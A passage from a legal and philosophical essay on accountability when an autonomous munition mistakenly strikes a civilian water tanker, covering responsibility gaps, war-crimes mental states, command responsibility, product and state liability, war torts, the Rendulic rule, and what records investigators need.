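The proof concerns feedback loops, in which people and machines react to each other. Each machine gets a score between 0 and 1 that combines how often it acts outside what people would approve and how independent its beliefs are of theirs. If the lowest score in the loop is *L*, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *L*. In a loop with *n* members, their shares of responsibility then add up to at most *n*(1 − *L*). With three members and a lowest score of 0.7, the total is at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. A loop of three leaves some responsibility unassigned whenever the lowest score is above about 0.67.

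The tanker case has no such loop. Each of the seven people who contributed to the strike influences what comes after them, but the munition influences none of them before it strikes. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that such one-way structures are "always governable", however autonomous the machines are. A loop could arise if the munitions reported back during the search, the staff redirected them, and they adapted to the staff's choices. Even then, their scores would have to be high. In the two examples with loops, a hospital and a trading firm, the scores are 0.175 and 0.621. Only the trading firm crosses the threshold, after Tibebu and Shemtaga make its software more autonomous.

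The proof also relies on the mistaken assumption that people can't foresee an outcome if they can't predict what the machine will do. In the original search, the commander could foresee the 64% chance of hitting a civilian truck, though not which truck it would be. If a loop of three with a score of 0.7 carried the same risk, the proof would wrongly limit the commander's foresight to 30%.

The second requirement causes problems even without a loop. In the careful version, the chance of hitting a truck was 4%, so none of the seven people could have more than 4% of the responsibility, and together they could have at most 28%. The framework also allows machines to have shares, but if all ten munitions had the same foresight, the total would still be only 68%. By the same reasoning, a drunk driver with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing somebody could be at most one-thousandth responsible for the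 death. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result by assuming that everyone's foresight adds up to at least 1 in the cases they call governable, but for rare accidents the total is usually lower.

Blame doesn't have to add up to 1. If two men push a third off a bridge, each may deserve as much blame as if he had done it alone. Tibebu and Shemtaga's simulations don't address these problems. They tested their formula on 3,000 randomly generated groups and it held every time, but they acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency. Their result therefore gives no reason to think blame is impossible in a chain of command.

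### Are responsibility gaps bad?

Tibebu and Shemtaga describe two camps in the wider debate. Fatalists, among whom they place Matthias, think the gap can't be closed. Deflationists, such as the philosopher Peter Königs, doubt the gap is a serious problem, since they think existing institutions can deal with whatever uncertainty remains.

The deflationists are right that a lack of blame isn't always a loss. If everyone in the careful version acted well, blaming nobody is correct, and better than inventing a culprit. The army can still explain what happened, compensate the family and repair the classifier.

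But people can also create gaps on purpose. A leader who wants to avoid blame has a reason to prefer a weapon whose mistakes are nobody's fault, and may then use force more readily. Jiang and Naumov's idea of responsibility for a gap is useful here, although their theorem doesn't cover what people know about a target. If the procurement officer had bought the image link, a crew member could have stopped the strike on the tanker, and would have been to blame if they had carelessly let it continue. If the officer chose the model without it so that nobody would be in that position, we can blame the officer for the gap, even if we can't blame anyone for misidentifying the tanker.

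## Whom can the law hold to account?

Carelessness alone is not generally a war crime, so a court trying the commander in the tanker case would have to ask what the commander intended or knew. The driver's family could instead sue the company that built the munition or the state that used it, but immunity blocks most such claims.

### The commander as defendant

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence, such as a death, if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have read the second test as requiring virtual certainty. A commander who knew there was a 64% chance of at least one false match was not virtually certain that the munitions would hit a civilian truck.

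The obvious charge would be intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The international lawyer Marta Bo writes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that war crimes of this kind require direct intent. The prosecutor would then have to show that the commander wanted to hit civilians, but all the evidence suggests that the commander wanted to hit launchers. It is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. However, this commander knew only that harm was likely, and a court might not find three deaths clearly excessive when rockets were landing on a town.

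Additional Protocol I may set a lower bar. Anyone who "wilfully" attacks civilians and causes death or serious injury commits a grave breach, which states must prosecute. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol takes "wilfully" to cover recklessness but not ordinary negligence. A person is reckless if they aren't certain of a result but accept that it may happen. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this reading in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo.

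A commander who knew the 64% figure and launched anyway accepted that the munitions might hit a civilian truck. But if accepting any possibility were enough, the 4% risk in the careful version would be criminal too, as would most artillery fire near a town. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat officer, the tribunal's appeals judges held that someone who orders an act must be aware of a substantial likelihood that it will lead to a crime, and that knowing of a low risk is not enough. The 64% risk appears to meet that standard, while the 4% risk does not. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) applies the judges' remark about low risks to command responsibility, although the judges were discussing orders.

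The prosecutor would also have to show that the commander carried out an attack on civilians. Bo cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who finds it unclear whether an unlawful attack caused by a system's failure counts as the act of the user or commander.

The table compares a commander who knew the error rate and the number of trucks with one who never asked. It assumes a court would treat the strike as the commander's act.

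| Mental state | Where it is enough | Commander who knew the odds | Commander who never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to hit civilians | All the war crimes discussed here | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Virtual certainty of hitting civilians | Article 30, unless the crime requires direct intent | Not guilty at 64% | Not guilty |
| Recklessness | "Wilfully" in Protocol I, on the ICRC's reading | Possibly guilty | Probably not guilty |
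| Negligence | Military discipline and some national criminal law | Liable if the risk was unreasonable | Liable |

This gives commanders an incentive not to estimate how many errors a weapon will make. A commander who multiplies the error rate by the number of trucks creates evidence of recklessness, while one who never asks is merely negligent. Courts can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but in a large staff the question can go unasked without anyone deliberately avoiding it. The tester knew the error rate, an intelligence analyst may have known about the fifty trucks, and neither told the other. A criminal court can't combine what two people knew to convict either of them.

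Autonomy can also expose a well-informed commander to more criminal liability than a pilot. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) explains that a soldier who attacks an ambulance in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if the belief is grossly negligent. A pilot who honestly mistook the tanker for a launcher would have the same defence. The commander who launched the munitions knowing that they would probably hit at least one civilian truck would not have it, because he or she held no mistaken belief about this vehicle.

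Repeating the search makes the problem harder. If the commander orders five such searches and their errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one civilian truck rises above 99%, which is close to virtual certainty. A prosecutor could argue that the commander therefore knew the campaign would hit a civilian truck. But the same argument would make nearly every long war criminal, because any army that fights for a year is virtually certain to hit some civilians by mistake. The argument is more convincing if the prosecutor can also show that the commander could have reduced the risk without giving up much, for instance by halving the search area.

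### A machine is not a subordinate

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by people under their effective control. It applies only if the commander knew about the crimes, or had enough reason to know, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

The munition doesn't fit this doctrine because it cannot form criminal intent or be punished. Heller notes that nearly all scholars agree on this, whether they support or oppose autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2015) adds that a commander might lack the technical knowledge to anticipate a particular unlawful act, or might be unable to stop it because communications failed or the robot acted too fast.

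The doctrine still covers the people who operate the munition. Suppose the officer in charge of the launch crew knew that civilian trucks filled the road and recklessly launched anyway. If this was a war crime, a superior who should have known about it and did nothing could also be guilty. The prosecutor might not need to identify the officer. In Naser Orić's case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it was enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the superior's control. But if no human committed a crime in the tanker case, there was no crime for a superior to prevent or punish.

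The standard for what a commander should have known also differs between courts. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers military commanders who "should have known" of their forces' crimes, which comes close to negligence. The judges in Blaškić, applying a different statute, required information that had actually put the superior on notice. Malik and colleagues, writing about autonomous cyber weapons, point out that a system acting at machine speed may produce no such information before it does harm.

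A second strike of the same kind would be easier to prosecute, and it would also be easier to blame someone for it. Heller argues that operators could hardly plead ignorance if they kept using a weapon they knew had behaved unpredictably. A court could then try the commander for his or her own recklessness without having to decide whether the munition was a subordinate.

Commanders can be held to account even for the first strike, because national military law can punish them for failing in their other duties even when there was no war crime. American military law, for example, makes dereliction of duty an offence even when it is only negligent. An army with such a law could charge the tanker commander with failing to check the legal reviewer's limit. The penalty would usually be much lighter than for a war crime, and the commander's own armed forces would decide whether to prosecute.

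### Do human mistakes go unpunished anyway?

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime. He thinks this counts against the weapons only if the accountability gap is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. A bombardier isn't a war criminal if an unexpected wind carries the bombs into a civilian area. Nor is a soldier who fires a missile at an ammunition depot if dozens of civilians arrive while the missile is in flight. Since neither has committed a crime, their commanders are not liable for failing to prevent one.

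Heller therefore thinks the important question is whether machines will make such mistakes more often than soldiers do. He identifies only one gap in command responsibility that is specific to autonomous weapons. It arises when a human is guilty but investigators cannot identify who, and the guilty person belongs to a group outside any military or civilian chain of command. He expects this to be very rare.

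Bo objects that comparing humans with machines misdescribes how armies use AI. Many states plan to combine the two. People label the training images and choose the target profiles, and the software then influences which targets other people consider. A mistake in one part of this system can make a mistake elsewhere almost inevitable. The false match in the tanker case could be called a machine error, but the engineer chose the loose threshold and the staff sent the munitions to a busy road. Anyone comparing error rates would have to decide which of these mistakes to count as the machine's.

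She also objects that Heller's baseline makes impunity look inevitable. She agrees that courts rarely punish mistakes in war, but blames this partly on laws that mainly criminalise intended harm and on governments that don't want to prosecute. The word "mistake" can also hide failures throughout the targeting process. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how a targeting specialist can blame the commander's demands while the commander blames the intelligence.

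Bo predicts that prosecutors will pay more attention to people who fail to supervise a system, and that courts will rely more on whether the accused could foresee the risk. In the tanker case, they would look at the staff who never checked the road. She also warns against blaming whoever is nearest. Research on aviation accidents found that blame stayed focused on pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. When she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

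In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) replies that some states, such as Ukraine, will use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers directly. A state that wants to use such a weapon must show that the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation. Heller accepts that lawyers should also study how people and machines work together, but he does not answer Bo's argument that the law could punish more human mistakes than it does now.

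Heller's comparison is a good reply to those who would ban autonomous weapons solely because some of their mistakes are not crimes. But it does not justify leaving such mistakes unpunished, whether a soldier or a machine makes them. It also covers only criminal liability, although an army can question, discipline or dismiss people whom no court would convict.

### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes in Afghanistan show what Heller's baseline can look like in practice. People selected the target in both.

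| | Kunduz, 3 October 2015 | Kabul, 29 August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The strike | A gunship crew fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital for about half an hour, believing it was a building that the Taliban had seized | A drone crew hit the car of an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, after the military took his water containers for explosives |
| Deaths | 42 | 10, including 7 children |
| Inquiry | US Central Command | The US Air Force's inspector general |
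| Findings | Human error and equipment failures. Some personnel broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but not intentionally | Confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law |
| Sanctions | Administrative or disciplinary measures against 16 people, but no criminal charges | None |

Heller is right about convictions in these cases, since nobody went on trial for either strike. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command when it published the Kunduz report, said the strike was not a war crime because it was unintentional. The ICC had jurisdiction because Afghanistan is a member, but in September 2021 its prosecutor chose to focus on crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State.

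The details of the Kunduz strike fit Bo's account better than the idea of one honest mistake. The crew took off in a hurry without the material that would have identified the hospital as a protected site. The aircraft's communications then partly failed. About a minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the hospital's coordinates, but nobody there realised they matched a location on the no-strike list. The inquiry found breaches of the law, so it is hard to attribute the lack of charges to a lack of wrongdoing. Military prosecutors could at least have considered dereliction of duty, which doesn't require an intention to harm civilians.

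The Kabul inquiry treated the strike as an honest mistake. The philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale argue that few if any civilian deaths from American drone strikes can be excused this way. In their view, the military's own practices distort what its members know, and the deaths often reflect relative disregard for civilians' safety. Their argument concerns moral blame, so it would not make the analysts' sincere belief about the water containers a crime. But it suggests that an inquiry should ask why the institution made such a belief so easy to hold.

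Two strikes can't show how often armies punish mistakes, especially since both received unusual attention. One hit an international charity. In the other, the Pentagon admitted its mistake only after the *New York Times* investigated who the driver was. Less visible mistakes probably lead to fewer sanctions.

Even so, the baseline for accountability is above zero. Sixteen people faced consequences after Kunduz, and in both cases investigators could question people about why they had chosen the target. In the careful version of the tanker case, the army would have no breach of duty to punish and nobody to question about the choice of vehicle. If autonomous weapons chose the targets in strikes like Kunduz, some accountability could disappear even if the number of criminal convictions stayed the same.

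### The company that built the munition

A prosecutor would find it even harder to convict the engineer who set the match threshold. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and the engineer may have finished the work years before the conflict began. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the engineer had the required state of mind.

Heller thinks that involving many people can make it easier to convict someone, because only one of them has to know enough. He imagines an autonomous weapon that kills police because it mistakes their uniforms for military ones. The programmer knew about this flaw, but the officer who activated the weapon did not. Heller suggests that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. This is doubtful, because if the officer is innocent, it is unclear whose crime the programmer aided. At the ICC, aiding also requires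 the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a programmer who sells flawed software usually only wants to sell it. Under the Rome Statute, a person can be guilty of committing a crime through someone who is innocent, but the programmer would then need the intent for the crime itself.

Civil liability looks more promising at first. In many countries, product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the victim can't prove negligence. If, in a certain evening light, the classifier mistakes every truck for a launcher, the family could argue that this is a design defect.

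American courts have already considered a similar claim. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In 1992, in Koohi v. United States, a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both. American law bars claims against the government over its forces' combat activities in wartime, and the court extended this protection to the manufacturers. It reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force in an authorised action, even if it attacks them by mistake.

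A separate defence protects contractors who followed the government's instructions. Under Boyle v. United Technologies, a 1988 Supreme Court case, a company avoids liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of dangers it alone knew about. If the army had accepted an error rate of 2 in 100 and the munition met it, the company could rely on this defence. If its engineers had hidden the problem with evening light, the company would lose the defence, but the reasoning in Koohi might still defeat the family's claim.

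*Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that states' near-blanket immunity from tort claims by civilians rests on policy rather than legal theory, and that the policy reasons are inadequate. Its case for letting civilians sue states is stronger than the case for suing contractors alone, because a manufacturer may have no say in where an army sends its munitions. In the tanker case, the commander chose a road where the legal reviewer had not approved the use of the munitions.

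### The state that used it

The strike is easy to attribute to a state. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a widely used statement of the rules, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. Malik and colleagues point out that this rule applies whoever or whatever carried out the attack. Nobody has to prove that the state controlled the munition's choice of target.

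*Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) also concludes that the state remains responsible for the weapon's effects, because a commander has the authority to approve its use. It proposes treating future weapons much like state organs if they could change their own rules of operation beyond a fixed framework. The tanker case doesn't require this approach because soldiers launched the munition under orders.

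The family would still have to show that the state broke a rule. In the original case, the staff's failure to check the road looks like a breach of the duty to take feasible precautions, and nobody would have to prove a crime. The version in which the staff were careful is harder, because lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake about a target violates the principle of distinction. If it doesn't, the strike was lawful and the state owes the family nothing. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Hathaway and Squires, 2026) adds that civilians often receive no compensation even when an attack was unlawful.

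Part of the reason is that the people harmed usually cannot bring the claim. International law traditionally leaves it to the driver's government, which may give it up in a peace settlement. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. If the family sued in its own country, the attacking state could claim immunity. In 2012 the International Court ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing victims of Nazi crimes to sue Germany in Italian courts. The family could sue in the attacking state's courts, but would then face rules like the one in Koohi.

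Sometimes a government obtains payment. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner, and the two states settled in 1996. Without admitting liability, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 for each death. After Kunduz, American officials made condolence payments of $6,000 for each death.

### War torts

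A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and in domestic law the same act can be both a tort and a crime. In *War torts*, a 2016 article on autonomous weapons, the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed an international equivalent, which she defined as a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible. She was concerned with cases where a weapon does something that looks like a war crime, such as sinking a cruise ship or shooting down a passenger jet, but nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. The state would have to pay even if no individual was guilty.

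Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, later extended the idea to every weapon and proposed that states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict even when the attack was lawful. War crimes trials would continue, because they serve a different purpose. In the original tanker case, either proposal could lead to payment if the breach was serious enough. In the careful version of the case, the family could rely on the earlier proposal only if the strike had violated IHL despite everyone's care. Under the later one, they would not have to prove a violation.

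The family would then have to prove only that the state's munition killed the driver and the two people with him, not what the commander was thinking or why the classifier failed. Someone would still have to set up a court, claims commission or fund, and decide who could apply and how directly the attack must have caused the harm.

Crootof also expects the cost to encourage states to reduce civilian harm, but whether it does depends on the amount paid per death. Suppose an image link adds $20,000 to the price of each munition, or $200,000 for the ten the commander uses up in one search. The original search should produce one false match on average. Suppose also that each mistaken strike kills three people. At $6,000 a death, the state should expect to pay $18,000 per search, so the link would cost more than it saved even if it prevented every mistaken strike. At $249,000 a death, the expected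 payment is about $750,000, and the link would pay for itself if it prevented more than about 27% of mistaken strikes.

Even a state defending itself against an invasion would have to pay for its lawful mistakes. This may seem unfair, but payment need not imply guilt. It shifts some of the loss from the driver's family to the state whose people the strike protected. A more serious difficulty is that states would have to agree to these payments, and those that fight most often would expect to pay the most.

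A family can also be compensated without anyone being held to account. A court could question the army about how the strike happened before deciding what to award. A fund that only checked whether the munition had killed the driver would pay sooner, but nobody would have to explain to the family why the classifier accepted the tanker as a target.

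## Can a strike be justified afterwards if nobody judged it at the time?

If the army did answer the tanker driver's family's questions, its answer could be an explanation, a justification or a rationalisation. An explanation gives the causes of the strike. Perhaps the classifier accepted the tanker because its long tank, in low light, resembled the launchers in the training images. A justification gives reasons why the strike was permissible. A rationalisation also gives reasons, but somebody supplies them later and nobody acted on them at the time. Suppose the army learns that the tanker had carried water to enemy troops a month earlier, and announces that it destroyed an enemy supply vehicle. Even if the delivery took place, nobody launched the munitions because of it.

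The same statement can be a justification from one officer and a rationalisation from another, depending on what each knew before the launch. An inquiry therefore has to establish who knew what and when.

### The information available at the time

Under IHL, investigators judge a commander on the information reasonably available when he or she decided, whatever came to light later. The United Kingdom affirmed this when it ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, in a declaration cited by Sari that refers to information "from all sources" reasonably available at the relevant time. In the careful version of the tanker case, the rule protects the commander, who had chosen an area with only two civilian trucks and a 4% risk of hitting one.

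Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general who did not deserve its protection. In late 1944, Lothar Rendulic's troops burned homes across northern Norway and drove out the inhabitants. He told an American tribunal at Nuremberg that he had feared a Soviet advance, which never came. In 1948 the judges acquitted him of the charge over Norway because they considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time".

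Nobuo Hayashi's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Lieber Institute, 2023) summarises later research on the case. Historians found that Rendulic thought some destruction was necessary, but probably did not think it necessary to devastate the whole region. That plan came from Josef Terboven, who governed occupied Norway for the Nazis and had political reasons for it. Hayashi concludes that Rendulic's plea of military necessity was most likely a rationalisation. Prosecutors never asked him why he had not varied the destruction according to the threat in each area, and the judges took his account at face value.

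Courts should now require a mistake to be reasonable as well as honest, and a mistake is not reasonable if the attacker failed to check the available information. But this test still assumes that the information was available to somebody. In the tanker case, the best evidence about the vehicle was an image that existed for a few seconds inside a munition. Hayashi leaves open what "available" means when the decision-maker may not be human.

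It seems fairest to count information as available to people if they could feasibly have arranged to see it. Counting only what reached a person would let an army protect its commanders by buying weapons that send nothing back, while counting everything the sensor picked up would make a commander answer for an image that nobody could have shown him or her. The launch crew could not have seen the image because their model had no link, but the state perhaps could have, because it chose that model. The commander knew that there would be no image, so he or she has to defend the decision to launch without one.

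A classifier's mistake can't be honest or dishonest, but investigators could test whether it was reasonable. If an image survived, they could show it, among many others, to trained crews who did not know what had happened. If most of the crews also took the tanker for a launcher, the army would have some evidence that the classifier did no worse than people would have done. The test could not show what anyone believed about the tanker at the time, because nobody had formed a belief about it.

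Such a test uses hindsight, which is acceptable when its purpose is to improve the weapon. ICRC librarian Charlotte Mohr reviewed *Honest Errors?*, the Asser Institute's book on the Rendulic case. She agreed that hindsight should stay out of the courtroom, but said it has a place "in the war room", where learning from mistakes saves lives.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue that nobody can ever justify the strike on the tanker, however well the army investigates it:

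1. To justify killing someone, people have to cite the reasons for which the killing was done and show that they were good enough.
2. The munition had no reasons.
3. Nobody else had a reason for attacking this vehicle.
4. Reasons that investigators find later are not reasons for which anyone acted.
5. So the army can explain the strike or rationalise it, but cannot justify it.

This argument resembles the view of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser that killing in war is permissible only if done for the right reasons, but this argument is about what anyone can truthfully say after a strike.

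An opponent of the first premise can claim that facts alone can justify an act. If the munition had hit a real launcher, the army could point to what the vehicle was, and the crew would have little reason to complain just because nobody had looked at them first. Hayashi raises a similar question about Norway. If the Soviets had come, the devastation would have slowed them down, so why should it matter that the Germans had planned it for another purpose?

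Criminal courts have sometimes thought that a justification matters only if the person knew of it when they acted. In 1850, English judges upheld the conviction of a constable named Dadson, who had shot a man running away with stolen wood. Constables were allowed to shoot escaping felons, and the man's earlier convictions made him a felon, but Dadson did not know about them. International humanitarian law is similar in one respect, since an army that skips a feasible check breaks the law even if it hits a military target such as a launcher.

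Appealing to the facts cannot justify the strike on the water tanker, because the tanker was civilian and no fact about it made it a lawful target. People who attack a civilian by mistake must show that they had good grounds for a false belief. A pilot could do this by describing what he saw, but nobody can do it for the tanker because nobody judged the target at the time.

The second premise is true of any weapon now in use, but it matters more for some than for others. Sari contrasts the Harpy, which dives on radars, with weapons like the SPICE-250, which match camera images against learned features. The Harpy attacks because it detects a hostile radar signal, and that signal also makes the target a military objective. An officer can therefore turn the explanation into a justification by saying that the army attacked the radar because it was a working part of the enemy's air defences. An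 image classifier responds to patterns that are only proxies for the legally relevant features. The resemblance between the camera image and the training images explains the attack on the tanker, but it would not have been a reason to kill anybody even if the vehicle had been a launcher.

### Do the commander's reasons carry through?

The third premise is the weakest, because the commander's reasons for launching may extend to each strike. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) considers whether people can use a contract to authorise a system's actions in advance. She calls this method an "advance control directive" and has in mind operations much too fast or too slow for human attention to follow.

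In the careful version, such a directive could provide considerable justification. Suppose the area contained two launchers and the two civilian trucks. With the same classifier, the commander should expect 1.8 correct matches and 0.04 false ones, so only about 2% of the matches would be wrong. The commander can truthfully say that they had good grounds to think whatever the munitions attacked would be a launcher. That belief applied to the tanker, although the commander had never heard of it. Similarly, a doctor who leaves instructions to give adrenaline to any patient with certain symptoms has a reason for each injection, even when the doctor has never met the patient.

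In the original search, with fifty civilian trucks, about 36% of the matches would be wrong. Whether that is too many depends on how sure an attacker has to be, and Sari finds that armies disagree about this. Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and the original search would just meet that standard. It would not meet the "reasonable certainty" that France and Spain require. Under the British manual, a target gets the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", which 36% probably is. Sari thinks the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. But all these standards are meant for a belief about a particular person or object. If an army may apply them to an average, a Norwegian commander could approve every strike in advance while expecting more than a third of them to be wrong.

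The commander's reasons can also expire. They no longer apply once the launchers have driven away, but the directive still permits the munitions to attack.

The commander's reasons do even less to justify a strike if software reinterprets the orders. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, examines agents built on large language models, which break a commander's goal into smaller tasks, direct sensors and remember earlier results. Such an agent might recall that shade had altered the colour of an enemy vehicle in a previous search, and so proceed with a lower level of confidence this time. In the tanker case, the engineer who set the munition's threshold can be asked about it, but with Davidovic's agent there may be no such person. She argues that human judgement must at least be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of a strike, and that agents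 which combine and interpret intelligence for lethal attacks cannot meet this minimum.

In her view, it isn't enough that the strike required a human decision. She imagines a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video proving the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. The prosecutor's signature was necessary for the charge, but the officer's omission was the main reason for the mistake.

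The attack on the tanker only partly meets this standard, because the commander supplied its purpose but the classifier identified the target. Davidovic mainly criticises the newer kind of agent, and she accepts that human involvement can reduce the safety risks of object recognition in one-way attack weapons. She says it is unclear how far armies have got with these agents, but the US Defense Department plans in its January 2026 strategy to use them "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

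The fourth premise correctly describes rationalisation, but people rationalise too. Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and is never afraid. In combat, bias and stress distort what soldiers perceive and decide, so a pilot's later account of why he fired may be partly a reconstruction. Investigators can at least test that account against what he said on the radio and how long he watched the vehicle, and the inquiries into Kunduz and Kabul could question the people involved. Rendulic's judges could have tested his account too, but did not.

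The sceptical argument therefore fails against the careful version, because the commander had good grounds for a belief that applied to the tanker. But those grounds applied equally to every other vehicle in the area.

### Policy, launch and strike

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three decisions as one. A state decides whether to use such munitions, a commander decides to launch them in a particular place, and then something determines which vehicle they hit.

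| What needs justifying | Who decides | What could justify it | Original search | Careful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy of using these munitions | The state and its senior officers | Evidence that they stop rockets with less harm to civilians than the alternatives would cause | Perhaps justified | Perhaps justified |
| The launch | The commander and staff | Good grounds to expect few mistakes in this area, and an aim worth the remaining risk | Unjustified, because the staff ignored the limit on civilian vehicles | Justified |
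| The strike on the tanker | Nobody | Evidence that this vehicle was a launcher | Nobody assessed any evidence about it | Nobody assessed any evidence about it |

A good policy doesn't excuse a bad launch, as the original search shows. The policy itself also needs evidence. If the munitions were tested only on a range in good light, the state cannot claim to know that they cause less harm than a crew would.

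A commander needs some understanding of the weapon to justify launching it. According to SIPRI, states and experts seem to agree that users should know something about how a system works and how it will interact with its surroundings. They disagree about whether unpredictability should be a reason to prohibit certain designs or uses, because so much depends on context. For example, a classifier that fails in evening light may be predictable enough at noon.

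Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, also give the most importance to the decision to deploy. They call a system opaque in practice if it is too large or changes too quickly for its users to examine, and opaque in principle if even its developers cannot fully understand it. A network trained on a large set of images is usually both. They argue that a commander of good character and experience can still use such a system responsibly, much as an animal handler can work well with an animal without knowing what it is thinking. The handler learns what the animal can do and when it is likely to fail.

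They treat judgement as a resource that runs out. A commander should normally not use an opaque system, and should consider it only if working without it would exhaust the judgement needed for other decisions. On an imaginary scale of remaining judgement, someone who starts the day at 100 and delegates tasks should finish close to 0. Finishing at 40 would mean that they had delegated too early.

This is sensible advice against casual use, but a poor justification for the launch in the tanker case. The commander's tiredness had no bearing on how many trucks were on the road. An inquiry also couldn't measure how much judgement the commander had left, and anyone whose munitions had hit a tanker would have a motive to remember being overwhelmed. Wood and Rebera themselves recognise that commanders can limit the area and duration of a search, but can't tell which limits would prevent a failure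 if nobody knows what makes the system fail. The tester in the tanker case at least recorded the trial conditions, so the commander could have confined the search to similar light.

Suppose the state's policy and the commander's decision to launch are both right, and the munition still hits the tanker. If the driver's family ask why it hit this truck, the army can tell them that the image passed the threshold, and perhaps that the low sun made its tank look like a set of launch tubes. But if they are asking why anybody thought he should be attacked, the answer is that nobody did. The army had accepted a small risk of hitting someone by mistake.

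A judge who convicts an innocent man after a fair trial can defend punishing criminals in general and the trial's procedure, but she can also say which evidence persuaded her that this man was guilty. His family can answer that the witness was lying. The driver's family can dispute the policy and the launch, but nobody made a judgement about the driver that they could dispute.

### Why not say the same about artillery?

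Suppose a gunnery officer has a report of launchers beside a wood and orders a barrage, and a shell hits a tanker truck that is driving past. If the driver's family ask why that truck was hit, the answer is again causal: the wind, the spread of the shells and when the driver set off. Nobody thinks the officer needed a reason for hitting that truck for the barrage to be justified.

But the officer, like the mortar crew in Leveringhaus's example, decided to attack a particular place, and investigators can ask about the report of launchers beside the wood. The law requires an answer to such questions. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried the officer Pavle Strugar over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the defence suggested that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. Sari describes how the judges looked for credible intelligence to support this and found none. In the case of another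 officer, Dragomir Milošević, the appeals judges refused to treat attacks as lawful merely because of the kind of zone they took place in, and insisted on examining specific incidents.

These cases show why "there were launchers in the area" is a weaker defence when the area is large. A barrage on a square 200 metres across covers 0.04 square kilometres. The search in the tanker case lasted three hours and covered 24 square kilometres, 600 times as much. The gunnery officer can be wrong about the wood but has evidence about it, whereas the commander of the search may know only that rockets have been coming from somewhere in the district.

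On the other hand, shells hit civilians and soldiers alike within the target area, while the munitions pass over most civilian trucks. Shelling all 24 square kilometres to destroy launchers in unknown positions would have killed far more people and been plainly unlawful. So the commander may have chosen the less harmful attack, even with less reason than a gunner to think that a launcher was at the exact point of impact. The comparison favours the munitions most when the alternative is heavy shelling, and least when a crew could have looked at the target.

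### What a usable record holds

All of these defences depend on evidence that somebody has to save. *Command Responsibility* (2021), an article on human control of autonomous weapons, would require designers to let commanders investigate why a weapon behaved unexpectedly. According to the ICRC, a draft report that CCW experts considered in 2026 went further, requiring systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A usable record of the tanker strike would contain at least the following.

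| Record | What investigators could learn | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | What the camera picked up before the dive | What was outside the frame |
| Software version | Which network, target profile and threshold the munition used | Why training produced a network that made this mistake |
| Confidence score | How closely the image matched the profile | How likely it was that the vehicle was a launcher |
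| Mission limits | The area, duration and number of munitions | Whether the staff had thought about the trucks on the road |
| Human approvals | Who authorised the launch, when, and with which documents | Whether they read the documents and weighed the risk |

A confidence score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the vehicle is a launcher only if tests have shown that scores of 0.9 are right nine times in ten under similar conditions. The tests must also have used a similar mix of launchers and trucks.

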